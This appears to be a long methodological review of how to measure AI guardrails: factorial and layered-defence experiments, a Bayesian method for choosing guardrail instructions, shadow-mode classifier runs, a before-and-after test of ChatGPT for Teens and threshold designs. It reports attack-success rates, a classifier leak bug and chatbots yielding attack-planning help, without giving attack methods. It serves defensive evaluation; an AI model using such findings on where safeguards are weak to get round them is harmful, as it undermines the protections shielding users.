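Without an interaction, the full system would reach 91%. A negative interaction usually means that the guardrails repair many of the same outputs. Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. If the four shares have independent errors of equal size, a tester needs four times as many prompts to estimate the interaction as precisely as the average effect of A.

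*SAFESHIELD* (2026) reports a real case with the same pattern. On 400 harmful prompts, attack success was 16.5% without the system's input and output checks, 6.75% with only the output check, and 0.25% with only the input check or with both. Removing the output check from the full system left attack success unchanged, so a removal test would show no benefit from it, but on its own it prevented 39 of 66 harmful answers. It may also help with other problems, since the developers tested it separately on made-up or unfaithful answers.

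Testing guardrails by adding them in a fixed order tends to favour whichever comes first. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) reports that the rate of successful defence rose from 32.4% to 45.1% with a check on the user's input, then to 48.4% with a check on the model's plan, and to 53.7% with all the guards. It concludes that the input guard contributed most. But that guard was added when there were the most failures left to prevent, and the reported sequence can't show how much it would have added after the others.

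Two safety instructions can work less well together than one of them does alone. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) measured recall, the share of cases a model should flag that it does flag. For Gemini 3 Flash, recall was 52.8% with neutral wording. Security wording raised it to 67.4% when used only in the user prompt, 98.5% when used only in the system prompt, and 85.7% when used in both. The combined gain was 27.4 points smaller than the sum of the two separate gains.

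The wording in the user prompt produced a gain of 14.6 points when the system prompt was neutral and a loss of 12.8 points when it was not, so its average effect was +0.9 points. A developer who saw only the average would think the wording harmless in the user prompt, but it should go in the system prompt alone.

### Testing combinations

A full factorial design tests every combination of the factors, which here are the guardrails. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) defines a main effect as the average influence of one factor, and an interaction as how far the factors' joint influence differs from the sum of their individual influences. With two guardrails, a guardrail's main effect equals its Shapley value. With more, the two can differ, because the main effect gives equal weight to every combination of the other guardrails, while the Shapley value gives equal weight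 to every order in which the guardrails can be added.

Researchers often fit a regression to the results, as *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) does for parts of a prompt. With a and b equal to 1 when a guardrail is on and 0 when it is off, the example becomes

aligned share = 80 + 6a + 5b − 5ab

The coefficient of 6 is A's effect when B is off. If the tester codes the switches as −1 and +1 instead, A's coefficient is half its average effect, so a published coefficient is hard to interpret unless the report states the coding.

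A three-way interaction is the change in the interaction between two guardrails when a third is switched on. *Compound Prompt Constraints* instead calculates it by adding the three individual effects to the baseline and subtracting the total from the result of the full combination. That difference also includes the interactions between pairs. If each of the three pairs had an interaction of −5 points and combining all three had no further effect, the formula would give −15 instead of zero.

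The main drawback of full factorial designs is the number of runs they need. N guardrails have 2 to the power N combinations, so each record needs 4 runs for two guardrails, 128 for seven and 1,024 for ten. For filters that only block, the tester can instead run the model once per record, have every filter judge the same prompts and replies, and work out the result of any combination from the saved verdicts. This doesn't work for instructions, because the model has to write a new reply for each combination of them.

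A fractional factorial design runs only some of the combinations, chosen so that each guardrail is on in half of them. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used one to test five changes to the training of small language models. Sengupta ran 16 of the 32 combinations, those with an odd number of changes switched on, and ran each twice.

Testing fewer combinations makes some effects impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing. In Sengupta's design, the measured effect of each change also includes any four-way interaction among the other four, and the measured interaction of each pair includes any three-way interaction among the other three. Running the same 16 combinations again reduces the noise but can't separate these effects. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that interactions among many components are small.

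Sengupta's selection also leaves out the combination with everything off. For testing guardrails, the other 16 combinations, which have an even number switched on, are a better choice because they include the base model. Testing a smaller fraction of the combinations is riskier. Eight combinations are enough to estimate the effects of seven guardrails, but each estimate then includes interactions between pairs of guardrails, which can be large when they overlap.

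One of the five changes, an extra gate in the model, lowered the error measure by 0.019 when Sengupta added it alone to the baseline, so anyone who tested it only that way would have had reason to adopt it. Across the selected combinations, however, it raised the error measure by an average of 0.0018, well within the margin of error.

When there are many candidate guardrails, testers can screen them first and then examine those that pass more closely. *TCARD* (2026) considered 15 prompt components and required exactly three in each prompt, which allows 455 combinations. It tested only 21 of these, each on 200 maths problems. Because every prompt had three components, the experiment could not show how any component performed alone.

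### Guardrails in sequence

Many systems run guardrails in sequence, so that each one determines what the next receives. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested three defences on a system that answers questions from a collection of documents. The layer that filters retrieved passages added 0.435 to the outcome score by itself, but only 0.148 when a later layer was also active, because the later layer would have rejected poisoned passages that the filter removed.

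*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) tested three layers alone, in pairs, and all together. Attacks succeeded 11.3% of the time with all three layers and 22.4% with the best pair, so each layer reduced attack success when added to the other two. The full system also blocked fewer harmless queries (4.8%) than the first and third layers together (6.9%) or the second and third (7.4%).

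If every layer could only block queries, adding one could never reduce the number of harmless queries blocked. Either some layer changes another's input, or the differences are noise. The paper's explanation is that the second layer reduces the load on the third, but this is incomplete because that pair had the highest false-positive rate of the three combinations.

In a sequence, even "removing" a guardrail can mean several things. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied Barbican, a gateway from their own research group that screens the tool calls of AI agents. Its early stages settle the clear cases and refer borderline ones to a small classifier. Of 25,000 test prompts, half of them malicious, 7,453 reached the classifier. Switching it off changed a different number of decisions depending on what the system did with those prompts:

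| Treatment of referred prompts with the classifier off | Decisions changed |
|---|---:|
| Pass them on as allowed, subject to later checks | 674 |
| Leave them unresolved, which usually leads to a block | 135 |
| Treat them as malicious, the system's own fallback | 12 |

A paper could report any of these three figures as the classifier's contribution. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also recommend leaving the classifier in place and replacing its answers with a constant. Always answering "malicious" changed 12 decisions, all for the better, while always answering "benign" changed 140, all for the worse. The classifier's answers could therefore affect only 152 prompts, all malicious, so no classifier in that position could do better than always answering "malicious".

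They confirmed this by installing a much stronger classifier, which changed only 16 decisions. In an earlier stage that helps decide which prompts to refer, the same classifier changed 1,015 decisions, improving 577 and worsening 438. Barbican is an extreme case because about 97% of the prompts it refers are malicious and its rules rarely release one. In a simulated system with public classifiers, where about half of the referred prompts were malicious, the removal and constant-answer tests gave much more similar results.

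Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed 19 layered defences. For 16 of them, components were removed or isolated to measure their contributions, and only one report fully stated what happened to the prompts that a removed stage would have handled.

A bug in how guardrails are connected can also look like an interaction between them. *The Price of Safety* (2026) reports that when four defences for an AI agent's memory were stacked, one component lost access to the memory store and failed on every question. The failure caused a crash, so the researchers noticed and fixed it before the reported runs. Without the crash, they might have concluded that the defences interfered with each other.

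#### Predicting a stack from separate tests

Developers sometimes estimate a stack's performance from tests of its parts. If two filters miss harmful prompts at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses on the same prompts, then

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Two filters that each miss 10% will together miss 1% if their misses are unrelated, but 6.4% if their misses have a correlation of 0.6. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula behind these figures and point out that it applies only when both filters see the same input. In a real stack, one layer may alter the prompt before the next receives it.

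One study tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older model chosen for its weak safety training. Tests of each safeguard on its own predicted that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. In every comparison precise enough to tell, the predictions also understated how often attacks succeeded. A developer relying on them would have expected a safer and more useful system than the real one.

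Of seven safeguards tested against one kind of attack, a separate classifier model helped most, reducing attack success from 74% to 3%. A second safeguard reduced it only to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference. Under another kind of attack, the classifier let through 19%, so its measured benefit depends on which attacks are tested.

How much each guardrail helps also depends on the model. *SafeRedirect* (2026) removed one part of a safety prompt at a time. Removing the part that explicitly permitted the model to fail at its task raised the defence's failure rate from 4.0% to 49.3% on Grok 4.1 Fast, but only from 27.0% to 40.3% on MiniMax M2.7. The relative importance of two other parts also differed greatly between models.

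### Estimating activation probabilities

Das Antar and colleagues developed a method for choosing among several guardrail instructions in a system prompt. It requires a set of records with correct answers, such as résumés rated by professionals. The method assigns each guardrail i an activation probability θᵢ and searches for probabilities that bring the model's answers close to the target data. In the AIhub interview, Das Antar compares this to mixing paints until they match a reference shade.

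The method is Bayesian, which means that it starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the user believes before seeing the data, and updates it. The prior for each θᵢ is a normal curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1. It treats a guardrail as equally likely to belong on or off. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Calculate the share of each label in the target data.
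2. Propose a new activation probability for every guardrail, close to the current one.
3. Toss a weighted coin for each guardrail, using its proposed probability, to decide whether it is on.
4. Have the model label the records with those guardrails, and calculate the share of each label.
5. Measure how far the two sets of shares differ, and accept or reject the proposal.
6. Repeat, discarding the first 2,500 steps and keeping 10,000 samples.

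The difference in step 5 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a share p of the target labels are "high quality" and the model gives that label to a share q, the divergence is

D = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)]

D is zero when the shares match and grows as they differ more. Das Antar and colleagues set the likelihood, which measures how well the guardrails fit the data, proportional to 1 ÷ D. The procedure accepts a proposal if its likelihood times its prior is at least as large as the same product for the current value. Otherwise, it accepts the proposal with a probability equal to the proposal's product divided by the current value's. The accepted values form the posterior, the updated distribution for each θᵢ.

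Running GPT-4o on 4,870 résumés with all 128 combinations of seven guardrails would have taken 623,360 queries. The researchers instead had GPT-4o label 800 résumés per combination, about 84% fewer queries, and trained a small neural network to predict its labels. The network reproduced GPT-4o's labels on held-out examples with an F1 score of 91%. The researchers describe this surrogate as optional for anyone who can afford to query the model directly.

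They propose three rules for using the posterior. The mean cut-off switches on every guardrail with a posterior mean above 0.5 and uses that combination for all records. The sample cut-off draws new probabilities for each record and switches on the guardrails whose probabilities are above 0.5. The third rule also draws new probabilities for each record, but then switches on each guardrail at random with its drawn probability.

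### Résumés and reoffending

The résumé data came from a 2004 hiring study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, and half the résumés were high quality. One of the seven guardrails was a distractor that contradicted the study's findings.

| Résumé guardrail | Posterior mean | 94% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1. Use general criteria, such as experience, gaps and skills | 0.37 | 0.00–0.78 |
| 2. Look for specific strengths, such as volunteering and languages | 0.36 | 0.00–0.76 |
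| 3. Look for features the study found in better résumés | 0.64 | 0.25–1.00 |
| 4. Ignore the applicant's name | 0.41 | 0.00–0.83 |
| 5. Ignore and do not infer gender | 0.42 | 0.00–0.85 |
| 6. Ignore and do not infer ethnicity | 0.52 | 0.09–0.99 |
| 7. Distractor: the opposite of guardrail 3 | 0.35 | 0.00–0.75 |

Das Antar and colleagues conclude that guardrails 3 and 6 gave the strongest alignment and that the method correctly rejected the distractor. They also ran the method on smaller groups of guardrails. Guardrails 1 and 2 had means of 0.54 and 0.58 when tested as a pair, but 0.38 and 0.36 when tested with guardrail 3, which the researchers say made the other two redundant. The three instructions about names, gender and ethnicity had means between 0.50 and 0.52 when tested together. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o's existing training against bias.

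Guardrail 3 may not work as well for other employers. It came from the same study as the résumés, so it described how the two groups in this dataset differed. Testing it on résumés from another source would be fairer.

For the second task, GPT-4o predicted whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, had reoffended within two years. The researchers repeated some of the 6,172 usable records to balance the outcomes across gender and ethnicity, which brought the total to 7,310. They trained a new surrogate, which reached an F1 score of 93.4%. This task had no distractor.

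| Reoffending guardrail | Posterior mean | 94% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1. Consider general risk factors, such as criminal associates and drugs | 0.56 | 0.11–1.00 |
| 2. Consider the degree of criminal involvement | 0.63 | 0.22–1.00 |
| 3. Consider signs of a criminal personality | 0.37 | 0.00–0.78 |
| 4. Consider any history of violence | 0.64 | 0.24–1.00 |
| 5–7. Ignore name; gender; ethnicity and race | 0.36 each | about 0.00–0.76 |

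The method selected guardrails 1, 2 and 4. The researchers think it rejected guardrail 3 because it overlaps with 1 and 4.

They then compared GPT-4o's answers with the correct labels using the F1 score:

| Guardrails used | F1, résumés | F1, reoffending |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Best fixed combination | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Mean cut-off | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Sample cut-off | 0.69 | 0.65 |
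| Weighted coin tosses | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The mean cut-off gave the most encouraging result. Using it to choose one combination of guardrails for each task matched the reported score of the best fixed combination on both tasks, but improved on using no guardrails by only 0.03 and 0.01.

An F1 score is also hard to interpret without a simple baseline. If half the records are positive, a program that answers "yes" to every record has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. That is higher than every score in the reoffending column. GPT-4o may still have been more accurate than this program, since F1 doesn't determine accuracy, but readers can't tell from the published scores.

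### Matching proportions instead of records

Das Antar and colleagues do not raise the objections that follow, which come from working through their published equations and procedures.

The likelihood compares only the overall shares of the labels. When half the résumés are high quality, a model that labels any half of them "high" gets a divergence of zero, which counts as a perfect fit, even if every label is wrong.

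A less extreme example shows how this could lead to the wrong choice. With one set of guardrails, a model labels 60% of résumés "high", and about 90% of all its labels are correct. With another set, it labels 49% "high" at random, and about half its labels are correct. The divergences are 0.0204 and 0.0002, so the random labels get a likelihood about 100 times as large.

The final F1 scores compare individual records, so they provide a separate check on the guardrails the method selects. But they can't show whether a rejected guardrail would have made the predictions more accurate. The distractor test has the same weakness, because a contradictory instruction will usually change the share of résumés the model labels "high", and the method could reject it for that reason alone.

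The inverse divergence also has no upper limit, so a combination of guardrails that happens to match the target shares almost exactly can outweigh all the others. Each guardrail's posterior mean then depends mostly on whether that combination included it.

#### The width of the intervals

Every interval in both tasks includes 0.5, which seems to mean that the evidence for each guardrail is weak. In fact, the procedure could hardly have produced narrower ones. It tosses each coin only once per proposal, so the average likelihood at a given θᵢ is

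θᵢ × (likelihood with the guardrail on) + (1 − θᵢ) × (likelihood with it off)

This is linear in θᵢ. Even if the guardrail were essential, so that the likelihood with it off was zero, the posterior would only be the prior multiplied by θᵢ, with a mean of about 0.65 and a 94% interval of about 0.25 to 1. If the guardrail instead ruined the fit, the mean would be about 0.35.

The reported means run from 0.35 to 0.64, so several guardrails are close to the limits. A mean of 0.64 is nearly the strongest result the procedure can give, so it doesn't indicate a moderate preference for the guardrail. More résumés wouldn't narrow the intervals much, because the likelihood depends on the shares of labels, not the number of records.

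### Why random mixtures should not win

Choosing guardrails by weighted coin tosses scored 0.71 on résumés, compared with 0.68 for the best fixed combination. Das Antar and colleagues explain that a fixed combination ignores differences between records, whereas their method samples guardrails anew for each one. But every résumé, weak or strong, has the same chance of getting a given combination, so the method can't match guardrails to the records they suit.

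Such a random mixture cannot be expected to beat its best component. The F1 score is

F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives. Across many records, the expected counts for a mixture are weighted averages of the counts for the fixed combinations, so the resulting F1 score lies between the lowest and highest of theirs. For example, a combination with 70 true positives and 60 errors scores 0.70, and one with 60 true positives and 80 errors scores 0.60. Using each for half the records gives 65 true positives and 70 errors, for a score of 0.65.

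The reported advantage must therefore have another cause. Chance probably doesn't account for the whole gap of 0.03, because it would typically move the difference between two scores by about 0.01 or less if the researchers scored all 4,870 résumés. A similar gap in the second task makes chance an even less likely explanation.

The baseline could also be too low. Finding the best fixed combination requires results for all 128 on every résumé, which the researchers say they avoided collecting from GPT-4o. If they chose the combination using the surrogate or the 800 résumés per combination, they could have missed the best one. If they took its score from the surrogate, the table compares simulated GPT-4o results with real ones. The researchers don't say how they chose or scored it.

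A third possible explanation is that the scores may have been calculated with a different kind of F1. The argument above applies to F1 for one class, which is how the paper defines it. Some researchers instead average the F1 scores of both classes, and a mixture can beat its components on that measure. On balanced data, always answering "yes" and always answering "no" each score 0.33, while choosing between them by coin toss scores 0.50 on average, even though it involves no better judgment.

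A simpler analysis of the same data would avoid these problems. To train the surrogate, the researchers collected 102,400 labels from GPT-4o, covering every combination of guardrails. These labels form a full factorial experiment, in which each guardrail is on for half of the labels and off for the rest. The résumés also have correct labels to compare these with.

A regression predicting whether each label is correct could estimate each guardrail's average effect and the interaction between each pair of guardrails. If about 70% of labels are correct, the standard error of each average effect would be roughly 0.3 percentage points, before correcting for the repeated use of each résumé.

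### Instructions to ignore demographics

The three instructions to ignore a defendant's name, gender, and ethnicity or race each had a posterior mean of 0.36 in the full reoffending test. When the researchers tested only these three, the means were between 0.42 and 0.49. They conclude that the instructions reduced alignment and sometimes did worse than no guardrails. They suggest that demographic details may give useful context, which people making decisions about defendants may legitimately consider.

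That explanation is doubtful because the data were balanced. If reoffending is equally common in every group, knowing a defendant's gender or ethnicity could improve a prediction only in combination with other facts, such as age or previous convictions. The instructions may instead have moved the share of defendants labelled as likely reoffenders away from the target, which would lower the posterior means even if the individual predictions got no worse. F1 scores with and without these three instructions would help settle the question, but the paper doesn't report them.

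Even if the instructions did make the predictions less accurate, they wouldn't necessarily be bad guardrails. When predictions are scored against records of reoffending, a model can score higher by using information a court may not want it to use. If the standard forbids using ethnicity, the right test uses counterfactual pairs that differ only in ethnicity. A guardrail could pass that test and still lower the F1 score.

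Das Antar and colleagues acknowledge that the method reproduces any flaws in the target data, and say that defining the target is the main difficulty in contested areas. No hiring or criminal justice experts evaluated the results. The method also estimates effects only for the dataset as a whole, so it can't show whether a guardrail helps one group of people and harms another.

They warn that guardrails chosen for one model may not suit another. Their preliminary experiments also suggested that the order of the instructions could affect the answers, so they randomised it. For longer lists, they suggest testing guardrails in batches that have related aims or interact strongly. This saves many runs but can miss overlaps between guardrails in different batches. In their tests, guardrails 1 and 2 looked useful until they were tested in the same batch as guardrail 3.

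## Evidence from guardrails in live use

Real users send prompts that testers didn't think of, and they react to the replies. Evidence from live use reflects both, but it is harder to interpret because testers control much less.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a filter records its decisions on live traffic without blocking anything. This lets a developer see how often the filter would intervene, and on what subjects, before it can refuse anyone needlessly.

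Because the model still answers the flagged prompts, the developer can also see what each block would have replaced. Suppose a filter flags 5,000 of 10 million prompts, and reviewers label the replies to a random 500 of them:

| What the model wrote | Sample of 500 | Estimate for all 5,000 | Result of switching the filter on |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Harmful answer | 60 | 600 | Repaired |
| Refusal | 190 | 1,900 | No change |
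| Sound answer | 250 | 2,500 | Spoiled |

The filter is worth switching on if a harmful answer is more than about four times as bad as a needless refusal. Nobody has to label the other 9,995,000 replies, because a filter that only blocks would not change them.

The drawback is that users receive the 600 harmful answers. A developer can keep an older filter active while the new one runs in shadow mode, but then the model never answers the prompts that the older filter blocks.

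#### Anthropic's classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains on examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how many conversations the filters would refuse on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a successor to these filters in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026.

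| System | Subject | Share of live traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---:|
| 2025 prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | about 44% |
| 2025 improved version | The same | about 1.74% |
| 2025 improved version | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without the filter |
| Earlier design, as measured in the 2026 paper | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.073% |
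| 2026 system | The same | 0.050% |

In the 2026 system, a probe (a small program that reads the model's internal activity) checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. The classifier flags fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges it receives.

The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report is about a third lower than their own figure for the earlier design, 0.073%. They compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, which would be a fall of 87%, but 0.073% is a better baseline because the 2025 figure measures something slightly different. It is an increase in refused conversations, for a filter on chemical weapons alone, whereas the 0.05% is a share of queries. A conversation can contain many queries, so the same filter would have a higher rate per conversation. The 2025 figure is also imprecise because it comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations. If the filter only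 added refusals, it added about 19, and the true increase could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

Low refusal rates matter only if the same system also stops attacks. In 2025, people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to defeat the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. The version with the 0.38-point increase in refusals was tested only automatically, and it cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to less than 5%. The 2026 evidence is stronger because the same system went through both the shadow run and about 1,700 hours of human attacks, which revealed one serious weakness.

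Sharma and colleagues also found that needless refusals rose more on chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would see a larger increase than 0.38 points.

#### What the flags leave out

In shadow mode, the filter flags questions but doesn't block them, so the test can't show how users respond to a block. A user who asks five questions about a flagged subject produces five flags. With blocking on, the same user might leave after the first block, or rephrase the question ten times. The live block rate could therefore be much lower or higher than the shadow rate, even if the same people arrive with the same questions.

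A shadow run also doesn't test whether the blocking works. During the 2025 attack tests, a programming error let up to 128 tokens through after the output filter had flagged a reply. A shadow run would have recorded the filter's correct decision without revealing the error.

If 1 query in 10,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and the filter caught them all, only a fifth of the 0.05% of queries it blocked would be correct blocks. Somebody has to read the flagged exchanges to find out how many were flagged correctly, and privacy rules may forbid that. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, suggest having a separate model estimate whether each of the filter's decisions was correct, without any person seeing the prompt.

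The tests used 13 public collections, each held out in turn to imitate unfamiliar traffic. One filter, Granite Guardian, was right 58% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 could tell the filter's right decisions from its wrong ones 84% of the time. Results were weaker for Qwen3Guard, a better filter. The best method there was 11 points more accurate on average than assuming that the filter was always right, but it helped on only 6 of the 13 collections.

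The filter's verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe", so a model that calls the verdict wrong is giving the opposite verdict. The method therefore amounts to checking the filter against a larger one, and it will miss any mistake that both make. Faulkner and colleagues did find errors that several of their evaluators missed, and they had no labelled production data to test on.

### Before-and-after tests

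A before-and-after test runs the same prompts before and after a company introduces a guardrail. Outsiders can do this even if they can't switch the guardrail off, but the result includes the effect of everything else that changed in the meantime.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that seem to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The advocacy group Common Sense Media had been testing teen accounts since 13 July, and repeated its tests between 25 August and 28 September. The group's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from each period, and rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

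The clearest comparison concerns crisis support. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers sent these prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and recorded whether each reply named a crisis hotline:

| Subject of prompt | Replies naming a hotline, before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
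| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |

The overall fall is about 20 prompts, but hotlines nearly disappeared from replies about depression and became much more common in replies about drugs. Changes this large within a subject are unlikely to be due to chance.

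Other measures changed less or improved. The share of replies that offered any resource (a hotline, a named kind of professional or general medical help) fell from 77% to 74%. That is a difference of about six prompts and could well be due to chance. The share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

More referrals aren't always better. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the experts judged that none of them needed one.

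Some safeguards worked. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play in the main set of prompts, and the clinicians judged much of the crisis advice sound. But ChatGPT had also refused the role-play requests before the launch, so those prompts could not show any improvement from the new mode.

#### What else changed

The "before" accounts already had protections for teenagers, including parental controls from September 2025. The test therefore compares two versions of the safeguards, and can't show what either adds to the base model. Several other things also differed between the two periods:

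- OpenAI may have updated the underlying model. Common Sense Media acknowledges that it can't separate such an update from the new teen settings.
- OpenAI revised its written rules for how the model should treat under-18s at the same time as it launched the new mode.
- The accounts were different. The earlier tests all used paid accounts, while the later ones used both free and paid ones.
- The accounts had different histories. The memory feature was on, so earlier conversations could influence later replies, and one 13-year-old's account had received 990 prompts before the launch while its successor received 450 after it.
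- OpenAI was comparing versions of ChatGPT on live users. In the middle of a simulated psychosis, ChatGPT asked the tester to choose between responses from "a new version".
- Features arrived on different dates. Alerts to parents about eating disorders started only on 10 September, more than two weeks into the second period.

Replies also became about half as long. Han's Korean experiments, described earlier, found that shorter replies leave out warnings, so some hotlines may be missing because the replies were shorter. Length can't be the main explanation, though, because hotlines became much more common in replies about substance use. The pattern looks more like a change in how ChatGPT handles each subject, but the test can't show whether the teen settings or a new model caused it.

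#### The dispute over alerts

OpenAI's main objection is to a different part of the assessment, the test of parental alerts. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert about dangerous conversations. Testers created more than a dozen new linked accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on each, but no alerts arrived.

OpenAI told Marketplace that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). A spokesman told NPR that a link takes several hours to activate and that the testers "didn't wait long enough" (KJZZ, *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*). The company also said that a technical fault may have delayed messages (Engadget, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

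Common Sense Media replied that several of the accounts had been linked for longer than the activation period and still produced no alerts. Before testing, it had also checked with OpenAI that the teen features were fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*.

The objection has some merit. Only accounts with a working link count as evidence, and there may be few of them. If there were six, seeing no alerts would still be consistent with a true alert rate as high as 39%. Half of the invented teenagers had eating disorders, and no alert was possible for them before 10 September.

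Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on an account's history, because the only accounts that produced alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations behind them. Those accounts had also been linked for weeks, so the activation delay could explain the result instead. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by linking a new account, waiting a few days without using it, and then starting the conversation.

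None of this affects the hotline figures, because teenagers get the new mode's replies whether or not a parent has linked an account. OpenAI's objection doesn't explain why ChatGPT stopped naming hotlines to users who described depression.

#### Adding a comparison group

Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have made the test much more informative. The adult accounts would show how replies changed without the teen settings, and the tester could subtract that change:

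effect = (teen after − teen before) − (adult after − adult before)

If hotline referrals on adult accounts had fallen from 30% to 22%, eight of the ten percentage points lost on teen accounts would probably have come from a general update and two from the teen settings. This comparison, called difference-in-differences, assumes the update would have affected both kinds of account equally. Common Sense Media tested accounts registered to 19-year-olds, but only after the launch and for a different purpose.

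OpenAI also introduced the new mode gradually, so for a short time some teen accounts had it and others didn't. A tester could have compared the two groups on the same day and avoided most of the problems in the list. Repeating the prompts several times before the launch would also have helped, because a single measurement may not be a stable baseline. The refusal rates that Dai and colleagues tracked could triple within two weeks without any announcement.

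OpenAI's response to a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a similar problem. The GAO obtained information useful for planning attacks from four chatbots, but had no controlled comparison with ordinary web search. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on the newer GPT-6 Astra and generally got more refusals, but the model changed as well as the safeguards.

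### Threshold designs

Many filters give each item a score and act only if the score exceeds a cut-off. An item that scores 0.801 is probably much like one that scores 0.799, but a filter with a cut-off of 0.8 blocks only the first. If outcomes differ sharply between items just above and just below the cut-off, the filter is the likely cause. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

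Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used this method to study 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one cut-off. It deleted comments that scored above a higher cut-off and warned the users who posted them.

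The cut-offs weren't absolute. Facebook also removed some low-scoring comments after users reported them, and other systems exempted some high-scoring ones. The researchers therefore divided the jump in the outcome by the jump in the chance of deletion:

effect at the cut-off = jump in average outcome ÷ jump in share deleted

Suppose that Facebook deletes 10% of comments just below the cut-off and 90% of those just above it, and that 24% of users with comments just below the cut-off break the rules again, compared with 20% of those with comments just above it. Deleting a comment then reduces the share of users who break the rules again by 5 percentage points (4 ÷ 0.8). This estimate applies to comments that Facebook deletes only because they cross the cut-off.

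In the real data, users just below the cut-off posted an average of about 13 comments over the next week, and users who had a comment deleted for the first time posted 4.6 fewer. Facebook took action against later comments an average of 0.23 times for users just below the cut-off, and 0.12 fewer times for those who had a comment deleted. Much of the decline in actions came from users posting less, but actions per comment also fell by roughly a quarter. After four weeks, the two groups no longer clearly differed in how much they posted, but the users who had a comment deleted still broke the rules less.

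Deleting a comment also reduced later rule-breaking in threads that had 20 or fewer comments at the time, including by other users. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on users or threads.

These results depend on Facebook's own systems to detect rule-breaking. A user who learned to write threats that the classifier missed would appear to have stopped making them. Comments just below the deletion cut-off were usually hidden, so the study compares deleting a comment with hiding it. Deletion might have a larger effect when compared with doing nothing.

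#### Applying the design to a language model

A company could use the same method on a language model's input filter. It would compare users whose prompts scored just above the cut-off with those whose prompts scored just below, and count how many in each group rephrased the request, came back the next day or sent another flagged prompt. The company needs only its existing logs and doesn't have to switch off any protection.

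The result of a threshold design applies only to borderline prompts. A filter might block many obviously dangerous requests and still do no good at the cut-off, where half of its blocks could be mistakes. So a developer can use the result to decide whether to move the cut-off slightly, but not to judge whether the filter as a whole is worth having.

The method is riskier for output filters that check a reply while the model is writing it. Such a filter stops the reply as soon as its score crosses the cut-off. A reply that was about to become extremely harmful may therefore have a recorded score just above the cut-off, as would a reply that was not going to get any worse. The replies just below the cut-off are all borderline, so the two groups are no longer alike. A developer can avoid this by using a score that the filter calculates from the prompt alone, before the reply begins.

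### Randomly withholding a guardrail

A company can get a cleaner comparison by switching the guardrail off for a small random share of users. Because the assignment is random, a model update or a change in the news affects users with and without the guardrail alike, and the result covers every flagged prompt, including those far from the cut-off.

For a filter, this means running it in shadow mode for, say, 1% of accounts and normally for the rest. The company then compares the two groups from each user's first flagged prompt onwards. The filter flagged that prompt in both groups but blocked the reply in only one, so later differences between them show how people respond to a block. The results would be harder to interpret if the company compared all later flags without this starting point, because blocking changes what users send next.

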